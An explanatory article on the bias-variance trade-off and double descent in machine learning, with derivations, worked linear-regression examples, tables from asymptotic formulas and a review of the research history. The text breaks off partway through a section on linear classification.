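# When more parameters cause overfitting and when they help: the bias-variance trade-off and double descent

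## What do the bias-variance trade-off and double descent each say?

The bias-variance trade-off and double descent are two patterns in how the error of a statistical or machine-learning model changes as the model grows. The trade-off is the older idea. A model with too few adjustable numbers cannot express the pattern in its data, while one with too many starts to fit chance features of that particular data, which is called overfitting. The best size lies somewhere between. In double descent, which became widely known in 2019, error on new data rises as the model approaches the size at which it can fit its training data exactly, then falls again beyond that size, sometimes to a lower level than at any smaller size. Both patterns occur, but in many neural networks (models built from layers of simple connected units) error just keeps falling as the model grows.

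### Terms

A model is a formula that turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction. Its $p$ parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula. Training searches for parameter values that make the predictions agree with a set of $n$ examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct answer, the label. The *training error* is the average error on those examples. The *test error* is the average error on new examples from the same source, and it is the one that matters to anyone using the model. Labels usually contain some *label noise*, which is random error such as a typing mistake or the jitter of a measuring instrument. No model can predict the noise in a new example, so test error has a minimum, and a model's *excess error* is the amount by which its test error exceeds that minimum.

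Polynomials show what happens as $p$ approaches $n$. A straight line has two parameters and will miss most of ten scattered points. A polynomial of degree nine has ten parameters, and exactly one such curve passes through all ten points, including their noise. Such an exact fit is called *interpolation*, and the smallest size at which a model can achieve it is the *interpolation threshold*. In linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of input features and the weights are the parameters, the threshold is normally at $p = n$. A model is *underparameterised* below the threshold and *overparameterised* above it.

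Above the threshold, many different parameter settings fit the training data exactly. Suppose the only training example has two features, both equal to 1, and the label 2. Weights of 2 and 0 fit it exactly, as do 5 and −3, 1 and 1, and infinitely many other pairs, so the result depends on the training procedure. The theory usually assumes the *minimum-norm solution*, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Here that is 1 and 1, with a sum of 2, compared with 4 for the first pair and 34 for the second. *Regularisation* is anything in training that favours simpler solutions. Ridge regression, for instance, adds to the training error a penalty proportional to the sum of squared parameters, which makes the weights smaller but the fit imperfect. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. Stopping training early often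 has an effect similar to that of the ridge penalty.

### The identity and the trade-off

The trade-off takes its name from a piece of algebra. Suppose the label at an input $x$ is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the true average answer and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Somebody draws a training set $S$ at random, trains a model on it and obtains the prediction $h_S(x)$. To find the squared error to expect on a new label, add and subtract $f(x)$ inside the square and multiply out:

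$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - h_S(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}_S\big[(f(x) - h_S(x))^2\big].$$

The cross term disappears because the noise in the new label averages to zero and has no connection with the training set. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) gives this step in full, with the names irreducible error and learning error for the two parts; the learning error is the excess error defined above. Now let $\bar h(x)$ be the average of the predictions over all possible training sets, and repeat the trick by adding and subtracting $\bar h(x)$. The new cross term also disappears, since $h_S(x)$ lies above and below its own average in equal measure. What remains is

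$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - h_S(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f(x) - \bar h(x))^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(h_S(x) - \bar h(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Squared bias is the error that would remain if we trained a model on a great many training sets and averaged the predictions. Variance is the spread of individual predictions around that average. When training starts from random parameter values, as in neural networks, the average also includes different starting values.

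The derivation assumes nothing about the model's size or how it is trained, so the identity holds for a straight line and for a network with a billion parameters, on either side of the interpolation threshold. However, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that the additive split is specific to squared error. The share of images that a model misclassifies, for example, does not divide so cleanly.

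The trade-off is the further claim that as a model grows, its bias falls and its variance rises. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) rightly separates this claim from the identity. It derives the identity first, then observes that more complex estimators *tend* to have lower bias and higher variance. If the claim holds, and bias falls quickly at first and slowly later, test error plotted against model size forms a U. When the model is too simple, bias dominates, and each added parameter removes more bias than it adds variance. As the model grows, bias falls more slowly while variance keeps rising, and eventually test error rises too. Training error keeps falling, so it doesn't show where test error starts to rise. The best size depends on the data source and the error measure, and a larger dataset can change it by lowering the variance.

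In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal (2019) traced the idea back to at least 1952, when the statistician Ulf Grenander called it an "uncertainty principle". Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat made it famous in machine learning with a 1992 paper. They brought the bias-variance decomposition to the field and also wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". The decomposition does not establish that claim. A fall in bias requires an equal rise in variance only if total error stays constant. Total error changes as a model grows, and the question is how. Bias and variance can fall together. Neal wanted textbooks to state that the decomposition does not imply a trade-off, since they often present it alongside the trade-off as if it were evidence.

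There is good evidence for the trade-off in particular methods. A $k$-nearest-neighbour predictor averages the labels of the $k$ training examples closest to the new input. With the inputs held fixed, its variance is proportional to $1/k$, so smaller neighbourhoods, which follow the data more closely, have higher variance. In linear regression below the threshold, again with fixed inputs, variance grows in proportion to $p$. Both results are theorems, and Geman and his co-authors found matching curves when they varied the neighbourhood size on handwritten digits. In their neural network experiments, however, variance dipped in the largest networks, which they attributed to difficulty getting the training to converge.

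General bounds on test error seemed to point the same way. If a model can express only a finite number $|\mathcal{H}|$ of different functions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of them has

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where error is the share of wrong classifications. The last term grows with the richness of the model, and similar bounds for infinite families grow with measures that often track the number of parameters. It is tempting to read the U straight off the right-hand side. But these are upper limits, valid for the worst case, and a high ceiling on the error of large models is compatible with a low error. Neal pointed out that the argument would need a lower bound, for the cases that arise in practice, to show that large models really do badly.

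### The second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. By then, practitioners were routinely training neural networks to zero training error. A standard textbook said this leads to poor predictions, but the predictions were often very good. Belkin and colleagues proposed a single curve to account for both the textbook's warning and these results. As model capacity grows, test error first follows the familiar U, falling and then rising to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where training error reaches zero. Beyond the threshold, training error stays at zero and test error falls again, typically below the bottom of the U.

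In this picture, the U is the left-hand part of a longer curve. A researcher who tries model sizes only up to the threshold, or barely past it, will see only classical overfitting. The bias-variance identity still holds past the threshold, but the claim that variance must keep rising does not. *Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?* describes the usual account, in which bias declines steadily while variance follows a bell-shaped curve, so their sum can fall, rise and fall again.

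The cleanest of the experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with $n = 10{,}000$ training images in ten classes. The model is a two-layer network called random Fourier features. Its first layer computes $N$ randomly chosen waves of the input, and training sets only the weights on those waves. That makes it linear regression on $N$ features, which a computer can solve directly. Where $N$ exceeded $n$, Belkin and colleagues took the minimum-norm solution. For small $N$, the test error followed a U-shaped curve as $N$ grew. It peaked at $N = 10{,}000$, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more features, the accuracy improved greatly and overtook that of the best model with fewer than 10,000 features. The limiting case of infinitely many features did better than any finite number.

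The sum of squared weights followed the same course, peaking at the threshold and then declining. Belkin and colleagues took this decline to be the mechanism of the second descent. A larger family of functions contains more that fit the data exactly, including smoother ones, and the minimum-norm rule selects one close to the smoothest. In a small example with ten data points and a different type of random feature, the norm fell from about 695 on their scale with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fit became visibly less jagged. The peak has a related cause, which is that there is no choice among exact fits at the threshold.

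Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, trained random-feature models on 3,000 MNIST images with a tiny penalty that pulled the weights towards a chosen point. Double descent appeared when that point was the origin, which favours small weights. As they moved the point further away, training settled on solutions with larger weights, and performance past the threshold deteriorated towards what classical theory predicts. So in these models, the second descent requires both a large $p$ and a training procedure that favours solutions with small weights.

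Belkin and colleagues also reported the curve for ordinary two-layer networks, in which training adjusts every weight, and for ensembles of decision trees, an interpretation that other researchers have disputed. The network experiment used 4,000 MNIST images. Each network had ten outputs and so had to match ten numbers per image. They therefore expected the threshold at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, and they saw the peak there. Sa-Couto and colleagues objected that each network below the threshold had started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, whereas each network above it had started afresh. When they repeated the experiment and changed the size at which this reuse stopped, the second descent moved with it. Belkin and colleagues had already partly addressed this concern with a run that used fresh starts throughout; the results were noisier, but the shape was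 still discernible. The objection is a serious reason to doubt the neatness of the original plot and the threshold position read from it, but it does not affect the random-feature results.

### Earlier sightings

Belkin and colleagues offered several reasons why statisticians had missed this pattern, even though it is easy to produce. Seeing the whole curve requires a family of models that can grow without limit, and classical work on linear models usually assumed a small, fixed set of features. Statisticians who did work with very flexible models almost always regularised them, which flattens the peak. Random features were introduced as a substitute for a method that needs more computation, and they save computation only while $N$ is far below $n$. With neural networks, the peak is narrow enough to fall between the model sizes an experimenter tries, and the common practice of stopping training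 once test error stops improving can hide it altogether. Scale was another reason. By the same count, the threshold for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, would be near a billion parameters, which is more than many of the networks then used on it had.

Loog, Viering and colleagues replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) that researchers had already noticed the effect. In 1989 Vallet, Cailton and Refregier trained classifiers by minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data and obtained a curve with the characteristic peak. They held the model fixed and varied the number of examples $n$, and found that test error rises as $n$ approaches the number of parameters $p$, then falls once $n$ passes it. Physicists studying learning plotted error against the ratio $\alpha = n/p$, which covers both changes in the amount of data and changes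 in model size. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings in the limit of very large models, that the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as $\alpha$ moves away from 1 in either direction. In this early theory, the improvement on the overparameterised side has a limit. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) summarises the theory as giving high error near $\alpha = 1$ and again near $\alpha = 0$, where there is almost no data per parameter, with lower error in between.

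In 1998, Robert Duin and Marina Skurichina showed that adding random, meaningless features to the inputs could improve a classifier stuck at the peak. In 2000, Duin published curves from real data, plotted against the number of features, that look much like those of Belkin and colleagues. Loog and colleagues granted that Belkin's 2019 paper went significantly further, since it extended the pattern from minimum-norm regression to neural networks and random forests. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes from this history that double descent is hardly a modern phenomenon of deep learning.

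### Three outcomes

In early experiments by Duin and by Skurichina and Duin, the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, showed no peak where minimum-norm regression had one. Its error changed in only one direction. As a model grows, its error can therefore follow a U-shaped curve with no second descent, show double descent, or fall steadily.

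A U-shaped error curve with no second descent is well documented for methods such as nearest neighbours, smoothing splines and single decision trees. Some of these methods cannot become more complex once they fit the training data exactly. A nearest-neighbour predictor, for example, reaches an exact fit at $k = 1$, and $k$ cannot go lower. The evidence for double descent is strongest in minimum-norm linear regression and related random-feature models, where mathematics and experiment agree. For monotone improvement, Neal cited 2015 experiments by Behnam Neyshabur and co-workers on networks with one hidden layer, using MNIST and a set of small colour photographs. As the networks were widened, test error fell and then levelled off without rising. On the usual evidence, large language models also improve steadily with size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*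 (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how these models' error changes with size, and suggests regularisation as a possible reason.

The shape of a plot does not always show which outcome occurred. A U-shaped curve may be the left part of a double-descent curve if the experimenter did not test larger models. A smooth decline may occur because the model has no peak, because regularisation has removed it, or because the model is still far below its threshold. Testing only widely spaced model sizes can also miss a narrow peak. *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* stresses in its advice to practitioners that the peak's height and position also vary with label noise and with how training selects a solution.

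*Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) describes random-feature models with noisy labels whose test error, plotted against the number of examples $n$, can have two peaks, one when $n$ equals the number of input dimensions and another when $n$ equals the number of parameters. The paper says that in most cases the error does not descend before the first peak, so the name "triple descent" is slightly inaccurate for those curves.

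## Why does error peak when a model can only just fit its data?

In least-squares regression, the peak comes from dividing by numbers close to zero. To compute the weights from the labels, training divides by how much the training examples vary in each direction of feature space. When the number of parameters $p$ is close to the number of training examples $n$, the examples usually barely vary in some directions, so a small error in a label causes a large error in the weights.

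Two examples with two features show this. Suppose the true label is the sum of the features, so both weights should be 1. The first training example has features 1 and 1 and the label 2. The second has features 1 and 1.01, and its label should be 2.01, but noise of 0.1 makes it 2.11. Only one pair of weights fits both examples exactly. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.01\,w_2 = 0.11$, so $w_2 = 11$ and $w_1 = -9$. The noise has moved each weight by 10, which is 100 times the size of the noise. The model still correctly predicts 2 for a new input of (1, 1), which resembles the training data, but it predicts −20 for (1, −1), where the right answer is 0.

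More data or more parameters would fix this. With a third example that has features 1 and −1 and the label 0, least squares gives weights of about 1.025 each. Alternatively, we could keep the original two examples and add a third feature, unrelated to the label, that equals 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. Infinitely many settings then fit exactly, and the minimum-norm solution has weights of about 1.02, 1.03 and −0.05. The useless feature helps because it differs enough between the two examples that a small weight on it can fit the noise. Duin and Skurichina's meaningless features, which lowered the error of a classifier at the peak, worked in a similar way.

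### Small singular values

For the general case, put the training features in a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition,

$$X = \sum_j s_j\, u_j v_j^\top .$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction in feature space, at right angles to the others, and $u_j$ is a pattern across the $n$ examples. The singular value $s_j$ measures how far the examples spread along $v_j$. In the two-example case, the singular values are about 2 and 0.005, because the examples lie almost on one line through the origin.

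Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, used this decomposition to locate the source of the peak. They wrote the labels as $Y = X\beta^* + E$, where $\beta^*$ is the best possible set of weights and $E$ holds the residuals, the part of each label that even those weights miss. Below the threshold, least squares gives $\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$. Substituting for $Y$ returns $\beta^*$ plus an error that depends on $E$. For a new input $x$, the prediction then differs from the best possible one by

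$$x\cdot\hat\beta - x\cdot\beta^* = \sum_j \frac{1}{s_j}\,(x\cdot v_j)\,(u_j\cdot E).$$

Above the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is $\hat\beta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Y$. The same sum appears, along with a bias term, $x\cdot\big(X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X - I\big)\beta^*$. The bias arises because the $n$ examples provide information about at most $n$ directions, and the minimum-norm solution has no component in the remaining $p-n$. The bias term involves no division by small numbers, so it stays bounded at the threshold, and the peak must come from the sum.

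Small singular values are most common near $p = n$ because the data vary little in the last direction to be covered. Suppose the number of features is fixed and examples are added one at a time. The first example adds variation in one direction. The second probably overlaps with it partly, so it adds less variation in a new direction. When $n$ is about to reach $p$, only one direction remains uncovered, and if there are many features, the next example is unlikely to point mostly along it. Further examples add variation in the directions already covered, including this last one, so the smallest singular value grows.

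With fewer examples than features, the data don't cover some directions at all. The minimum-norm solution has zero weight along these directions, so they add bias but don't amplify noise. Directions that the data cover only slightly do amplify it. For 100 examples with $p > 100$ independent, normally distributed features of variance 1, the smallest singular value of the data matrix averages at least $\sqrt{p} - 10$, which is 1 with 121 features and 10 with 400.

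The peak can occur at a precise point even in a tiny problem. datascienceconfidential's *Double Descent Explained* simulates ten noisy points from a cubic curve and fits them with a constant, a straight-line term and a growing number of random step functions. Test error is highest with eight step functions, when the model has ten terms to fit ten points.

### Three ingredients

Each term in the sum is a product of three factors, so all three must be present for the error to explode:

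- **Small singular values.** The training examples vary slightly, but not by exactly zero, in some direction, which makes $1/s_j$ large.
- **Test inputs that vary in that direction.** If $x\cdot v_j$ is near zero, the wrong weights do no harm.
- **Residual errors.** If the best possible model fits the training labels perfectly, $E$ is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on an artificial dataset and three real ones, on Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy. The number of features in each dataset fixes the number of parameters, so they varied the number of examples. Test error spiked at $n = p$ in all four datasets. They then removed one factor at a time. They removed the small singular values by setting every value below a cutoff to zero. They stopped the test inputs from varying in the poorly covered directions by projecting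 those inputs onto the directions in which the training data varied most. They removed the residual errors by fitting a linear model to the whole dataset and replacing the real labels with its predictions.

They reported that each intervention prevented double descent in every dataset. The web version, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, says only that the first two interventions diminish the peak or remove it entirely. This is consistent with the formula, since a low cutoff leaves some fairly small singular values in place. The peak disappears when there are no residual errors.

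Residuals can also arise without random noise, because the true relationship is curved and the model is linear, or because the model lacks a relevant feature. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrated this by fitting polynomials to the function $2x + \cos(25x)$. A polynomial of low degree cannot follow the rapid wave, so part of the wave is left over and acts like noise, even if every label is exact. *Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models* (2025) derives the same condition using methods from statistical physics. In its linear-regression calculation, the gap between training and test error diverges at $p = n$ as long as the residual is nonzero.

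Test error depends on the direction of the residuals as well as their size. In experiments published on ICLR Blogposts, pushing the residuals towards the singular vector $u_j$ with the smallest singular value raised test error by a factor of 10 to 1,000 without changing training error.

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, found much the same requirements in an engineering problem. They reconstructed weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 points, from at most 200 sensors. Their method described each map as a mixture of 100 patterns learned from earlier maps, so the threshold was at 100 sensors. They tried all 16 combinations of four two-way choices: how to place the sensors, whether the maps contained anything beyond the 100 patterns, whether the readings were noisy, and whether to regularise. Regularisation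 suppressed the spike completely. They explained the spikes that occurred without it as a "pathological signal" entering an "amplifier". The signal was noise or temperature variation outside the 100 patterns, and the amplifier was a set of sensors whose readings barely distinguished some patterns. The amplifier usually arose near 100 sensors, though sometimes with fewer. Engineers often use exactly as many sensors as patterns, which Klishin and colleagues identified as the worst possible choice.

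### A formula for the whole curve

The sum over singular values applies to one particular dataset. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived what it comes to for large random datasets. In the simplest case, the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and the label is a weighted sum of all $p$ features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The signal strength $r^2$ is the sum of the squared true weights. As $n$ and $p$ grow with the ratio $g = p/n$ fixed, the excess error approaches

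$$\text{excess error} \to \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g < 1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right) + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{g-1} & g > 1. \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the model has every relevant feature and enough data to estimate every weight, so it has no bias and all the excess error is variance. Above the threshold, the term with $r^2$ is squared bias, which arises because the training examples span only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions. Because the features have no preferred direction, the minimum-norm solution captures on average $n/p$ of the squared length of the true weights and misses the rest. The term with $\sigma^2$ is again variance.

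Hastie and colleagues hold the total signal $r^2$ fixed as $p$ changes. A larger $p$ therefore defines a different problem, in which the same signal is spread over more features, rather than giving the model useful features it previously lacked. Because there is no bias for extra parameters to remove, the curve has no first descent and error rises from the start.

The table applies the formula to $n = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$. The last column comes from a related formula for the sum of squared fitted weights, which is $r^2 + \sigma^2 g/(1-g)$ below the threshold and $r^2/g + \sigma^2/(g-1)$ above it.

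| Parameters $p$ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 104 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 181 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Always predict zero | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The formula gives the limit for large $n$ and $p$, so these figures are approximate for 100 examples. They are least reliable at $p = 99$, where the result can differ enormously from one dataset to the next.

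With 99 parameters, the sum of squared weights is about twenty times its true value of 5, and almost all of it is amplified noise. Past the threshold, the weights shrink, as they did in Belkin and colleagues' experiments, because training can spread them over more features. The variance shrinks with them, but bias rises because 100 examples cover a shrinking share of the feature space. Total error falls as long as variance falls faster than bias rises.

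So excess error has a second descent, from an unlimited height at the threshold to 3.5 at 181 parameters, but this is still higher than the excess error of any model with 77 parameters or fewer. Hastie and colleagues found that in this setting the lowest error is always on the underparameterised side. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly warns against taking double descent to mean that larger models always predict better. Large models can predict better than small ones under other assumptions, for instance when each added feature brings new information about the label.

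What happens far beyond the threshold depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, $r^2/\sigma^2$. Always predicting zero has an excess error of $r^2$. Compared with that, fitting an overparameterised model recovers signal worth $r^2/g$ and adds variance of $\sigma^2/(g-1)$. It is therefore better than predicting zero only if

$$\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2} > \frac{g}{g-1}.$$

The right-hand side is greater than 1 for every $g$ and approaches 1 as the model grows, so if the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 or less, no overparameterised model in this setting can do better than always predicting zero. After the peak, the error falls steadily towards $r^2$, but only because the model's predictions shrink towards zero.

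If the ratio, $S$, is greater than 1, a large enough model beats predicting zero. Above the threshold, error is lowest at $g = \sqrt{S}/(\sqrt{S}-1)$, then rises back towards $r^2$ as bias grows faster than variance falls. With $S = 5$ and 100 examples, the minimum is at 181 parameters, which is why the table includes that row. Below the threshold, fitting beats predicting zero if $g < S/(S+1)$. In this example, fitting a model with between about 83 and 125 parameters therefore gives worse predictions than ignoring the data and predicting zero.

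### Generalized aliasing

Hastie and colleagues' formula averages over randomly drawn features, but scientists and engineers often choose their features and measurement points deliberately. They may want to know whether a particular choice will produce a peak. *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design* (Transtrum, Hart and colleagues, *Physical Review Research*, 2025) offers a way to find out before collecting any labels.

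The term "aliasing" comes from signal processing. If an engineer samples a wave at $n$ equally spaced points, a faster wave with $n$ additional cycles takes exactly the same values at those points, so a model that contains only the slower wave will attribute the faster wave's strength to it. Transtrum and colleagues extended the idea to any features by imagining a list of features long enough to express the labels exactly, noise included. The model uses the first $p$ features, with true weights $\theta_M$, and omits the rest, with true weights $\theta_U$. If $X$ holds the values of the modelled features at the training points and $Z$ holds those of the omitted features, the labels are $X\theta_M + Z\theta_U$.

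Training multiplies the labels by the pseudoinverse $X^+$, the matrix that gives the least-squares solution below the threshold and the minimum-norm solution above it. The resulting error in the weights has three parts at right angles to one another, so their squares add:

$$\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\theta_U\|^2}_{\text{model insufficiency}} + \underbrace{\|(I - X^+X)\,\theta_M\|^2}_{\text{data insufficiency}} + \underbrace{\|X^+Z\,\theta_U\|^2}_{\text{aliasing}}.$$

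Adding features can only reduce model insufficiency, which is the signal that the model leaves out, and can only increase data insufficiency, which is the part of the modelled signal that the training points cannot determine. Transtrum and colleagues attributed the peak to aliasing, in which fitting assigns omitted signal to the features in the model. The amplification is the same as before, because the pseudoinverse $X^+$ can magnify the omitted signal by as much as $1/s_{\min}$, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of $X$.

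The paper's main theorem says that adding a feature cannot lower the maximum magnification if the new column is linearly independent of the existing ones at the training points, meaning that no weighted sum of them reproduces it, and cannot raise it if the new column is dependent. The proof uses the fact that appending a column $z$ to $X$ adds $zz^\top$ to $XX^\top$, which cannot lower any eigenvalue (the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ are the squared singular values of $X$). A dependent column creates no new nonzero eigenvalue, so the smallest nonzero eigenvalue stays the same or rises. An independent column makes one zero eigenvalue positive, and by a classical theorem this eigenvalue is no larger than the previous smallest nonzero one.

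With $n$ training points, at most $n$ columns can be linearly independent. With random features, the first $n$ columns are normally independent, and every later column is a linear combination of them. The magnification therefore rises until $p = n$ and falls afterwards, which produces the single peak of double descent.

The theorem also covers cases where the peak is somewhere else or does not occur. The discrete Fourier transform fits $n$ waves to $n$ equally spaced points, which puts it exactly at the threshold, yet engineers routinely use it on noisy signals. This is safe because the waves are at right angles at those points, so all the singular values are equal and none is small. Transtrum and colleagues showed how much this depends on the spacing by solving a simple differential equation with sine waves and 32 points. Error was lowest at the threshold when the points were evenly spaced,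 but a peak appeared there when they shifted the points slightly at random.

In another example, they predicted the energy of platinum-copper alloys from terms for interactions among groups of atoms, using 600 training points. When they added the terms in random order, error peaked at 600 terms and was lowest for the largest models. Materials scientists usually add pairs of atoms before triplets and short-range interactions before long-range ones. In that order, error had several peaks, at points where the added terms changed from independent to dependent, and there was no notable change at 600. The best model in this order was small and more accurate than the best model in the random order.

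Two other papers support the view that the number of independent directions matters more than the number of parameters. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) examines a linear recurrent model in which the influence of older inputs fades so quickly that only a few directions remain numerically distinguishable. The model's error has no peak where random projections of the same size have a clear one. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) attributes the single peak at $p = n$ to the assumption that all features have the same scale, and describes other designs with more than one peak.

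Generalized aliasing adds to the three ingredients a test that modellers can run on a specific design. The matrix $X^+Z$ contains no labels, so they can calculate its maximum magnification in advance and reduce it by choosing different features or measurement points. Transtrum and colleagues found that, for a model made of 100 Legendre polynomials (a standard family of curves), the magnification was many orders of magnitude larger with randomly chosen points than with a well-known set of specially placed points.

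However, the magnification is only a worst case, because the actual error also depends on $\theta_U$, which nobody can know without labels. If the omitted signal is zero, even a huge magnification adds no error. Klishin and colleagues say the method accurately predicts where peaks occur, but not the exact shape of the error curve. To predict the shape, their own theory uses estimates of the noise and of how strongly each pattern varies in past data.

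These derivations all concern models that are linear in their parameters. The same mathematics applies to some very wide networks, which change so little during training that they behave like linear regression on fixed features. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the peak as rigorously explained for linear regression, random features and related methods, but says a complete theory is still lacking.

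For other networks the evidence is experimental. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared ordinary training, which produces a single network, with an approximate Bayesian method that averages the predictions of many. Error peaked near the threshold with ordinary training but had no pronounced peak with averaging. They also tried random labels with ten classes, where the best strategy is to give every class the same probability. At the peak, the error with averaging stayed close to that of this strategy, while the error with ordinary training was about four times as high. These results fit an explanation based on variance, since averaging removes differences between individual solutions, but they don't show that small singular values cause those differences.

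## When does a model far past the peak beat a smaller one?

A model far past the peak can beat every smaller one if small models leave out much of the signal, or if extra features make the useful directions in the data stand out from the rest. Neither condition holds in the equal-features case of the previous section, where a model below the threshold had the lowest excess error. The result also depends on the noise level and on which exact fit training produces.

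### Signal that small models lack

Hastie and colleagues also analysed a *misspecified model*, one that lacks some of the features on which the label depends. The features are again independent with variance 1, and the total signal strength is again $r^2$, but the model uses only the first $p$ features and misses a share $m$ of the signal. Because the missing features are unrelated to the ones in the model, their effect on the labels looks just like noise. The excess error therefore follows from the earlier formula in three steps: reduce the signal to $(1-m)r^2$, raise the noise variance to $\sigma^2 + mr^2$, and add $mr^2$ for the part of the answer that the model cannot express. With $g = p/n$ as before,

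$$\text{excess error} \to \begin{cases} mr^2 + (mr^2+\sigma^2)\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g < 1,\\[2ex] mr^2 + (1-m)\,r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right) + (mr^2+\sigma^2)\,\dfrac{1}{g-1} & g > 1. \end{cases}$$

The shape of the curve now depends on how fast $m$ shrinks as the model grows. Hastie and colleagues used $m = (1+g)^{-a}$. The larger $a$ is, the more of the signal the first features carry. The exponent depends on both the problem and the order in which the modeller adds features. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) also links the extent of double descent to that order. The table applies the formula to 100 examples with $r^2 = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

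| Exponent $a$ | Signal in the first 100 features | Best size below the threshold | Best size above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 parameters, excess error 5.0 | about 530 parameters, excess error 4.6 |
| 2 | 75% | 21 parameters, excess error 4.6 | about 280 parameters, excess error 4.1 |
| 5 | 97% | 41 parameters, excess error 2.2 | about 190 parameters, excess error 3.5 |

The signal-to-noise ratio $S = r^2/\sigma^2$ is 5 in every row, but the best model size is past the threshold in the first two rows and before it in the third. The middle row shows the full double descent curve. Error falls to 4.6, diverges at 100 parameters, then falls to 4.1. As more parameters are added, it rises back towards 5, the error of always predicting zero.

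In the first row, error rises from the first parameter. When the model is tiny, adding features gains signal at a rate of $ar^2$ per unit of $g$ but adds variance at a rate of $r^2+\sigma^2$, because almost all of the signal still acts as noise. The first features therefore help only if $a > 1 + 1/S$. Hastie and colleagues showed that if $a$ is at or below $1 + 1/S$, no model below the threshold beats predicting zero. If $S$ also exceeds 1, some model above the threshold does, so the best size lies past the threshold. The best size can also lie there when $a$ is larger, as in the middle row. If $S$ is 1 or less, no overparameterised model in this setting beats predicting zero.

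In the middle row, the large model wins mainly because its variance is lower. The variance is about 1.2 at the small optimum and 0.8 at the large one, while the squared bias, counting the missing signal, is about 3.4 and 3.3. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution recovers a share $(1-m)/g$ of the total signal. This share can grow only if new features carry more signal than the average feature already in the model, and with $m = (1+g)^{-a}$ they always carry less. Adding features past the threshold therefore shrinks the missing signal but raises the total bias, so the second descent comes from falling variance.

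The advantage can also be small. With $a = 1$, the best model beats predicting zero by less than 8%. A well-chosen ridge penalty lowers the error at every model size and changes which size is best. In Hastie and colleagues' plots for $a = 2$, ridge regression with the best penalty had its lowest error close to $p = n$, where the minimum-norm solution does worst.

### Linear classification

A similar rule holds for models that choose between two classes, but the threshold is reached at a smaller size because the model only has to put each training example on the correct side of a boundary, rather than match a number. The interpolation threshold is the size at which the classes become *linearly separable*, meaning that some weighted sum of the features is positive for every training example of one class and negative for every example of the other.

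Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, calculated the ratio of parameters to training examples, $p/n$, at which the classes become linearly separable when the features are normally distributed. For large datasets, the change is sharp and occurs at exactly 1/2 if the labels are unrelated to the features, or at a lower ratio if they are related.

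They trained the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. They used the logistic loss, which penalises wrong classifications and low-confidence ones. Below the threshold, gradient descent converges to a single best fit. Above it, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that gives the boundary with the widest margin, which is the solution of the linear support vector machine.

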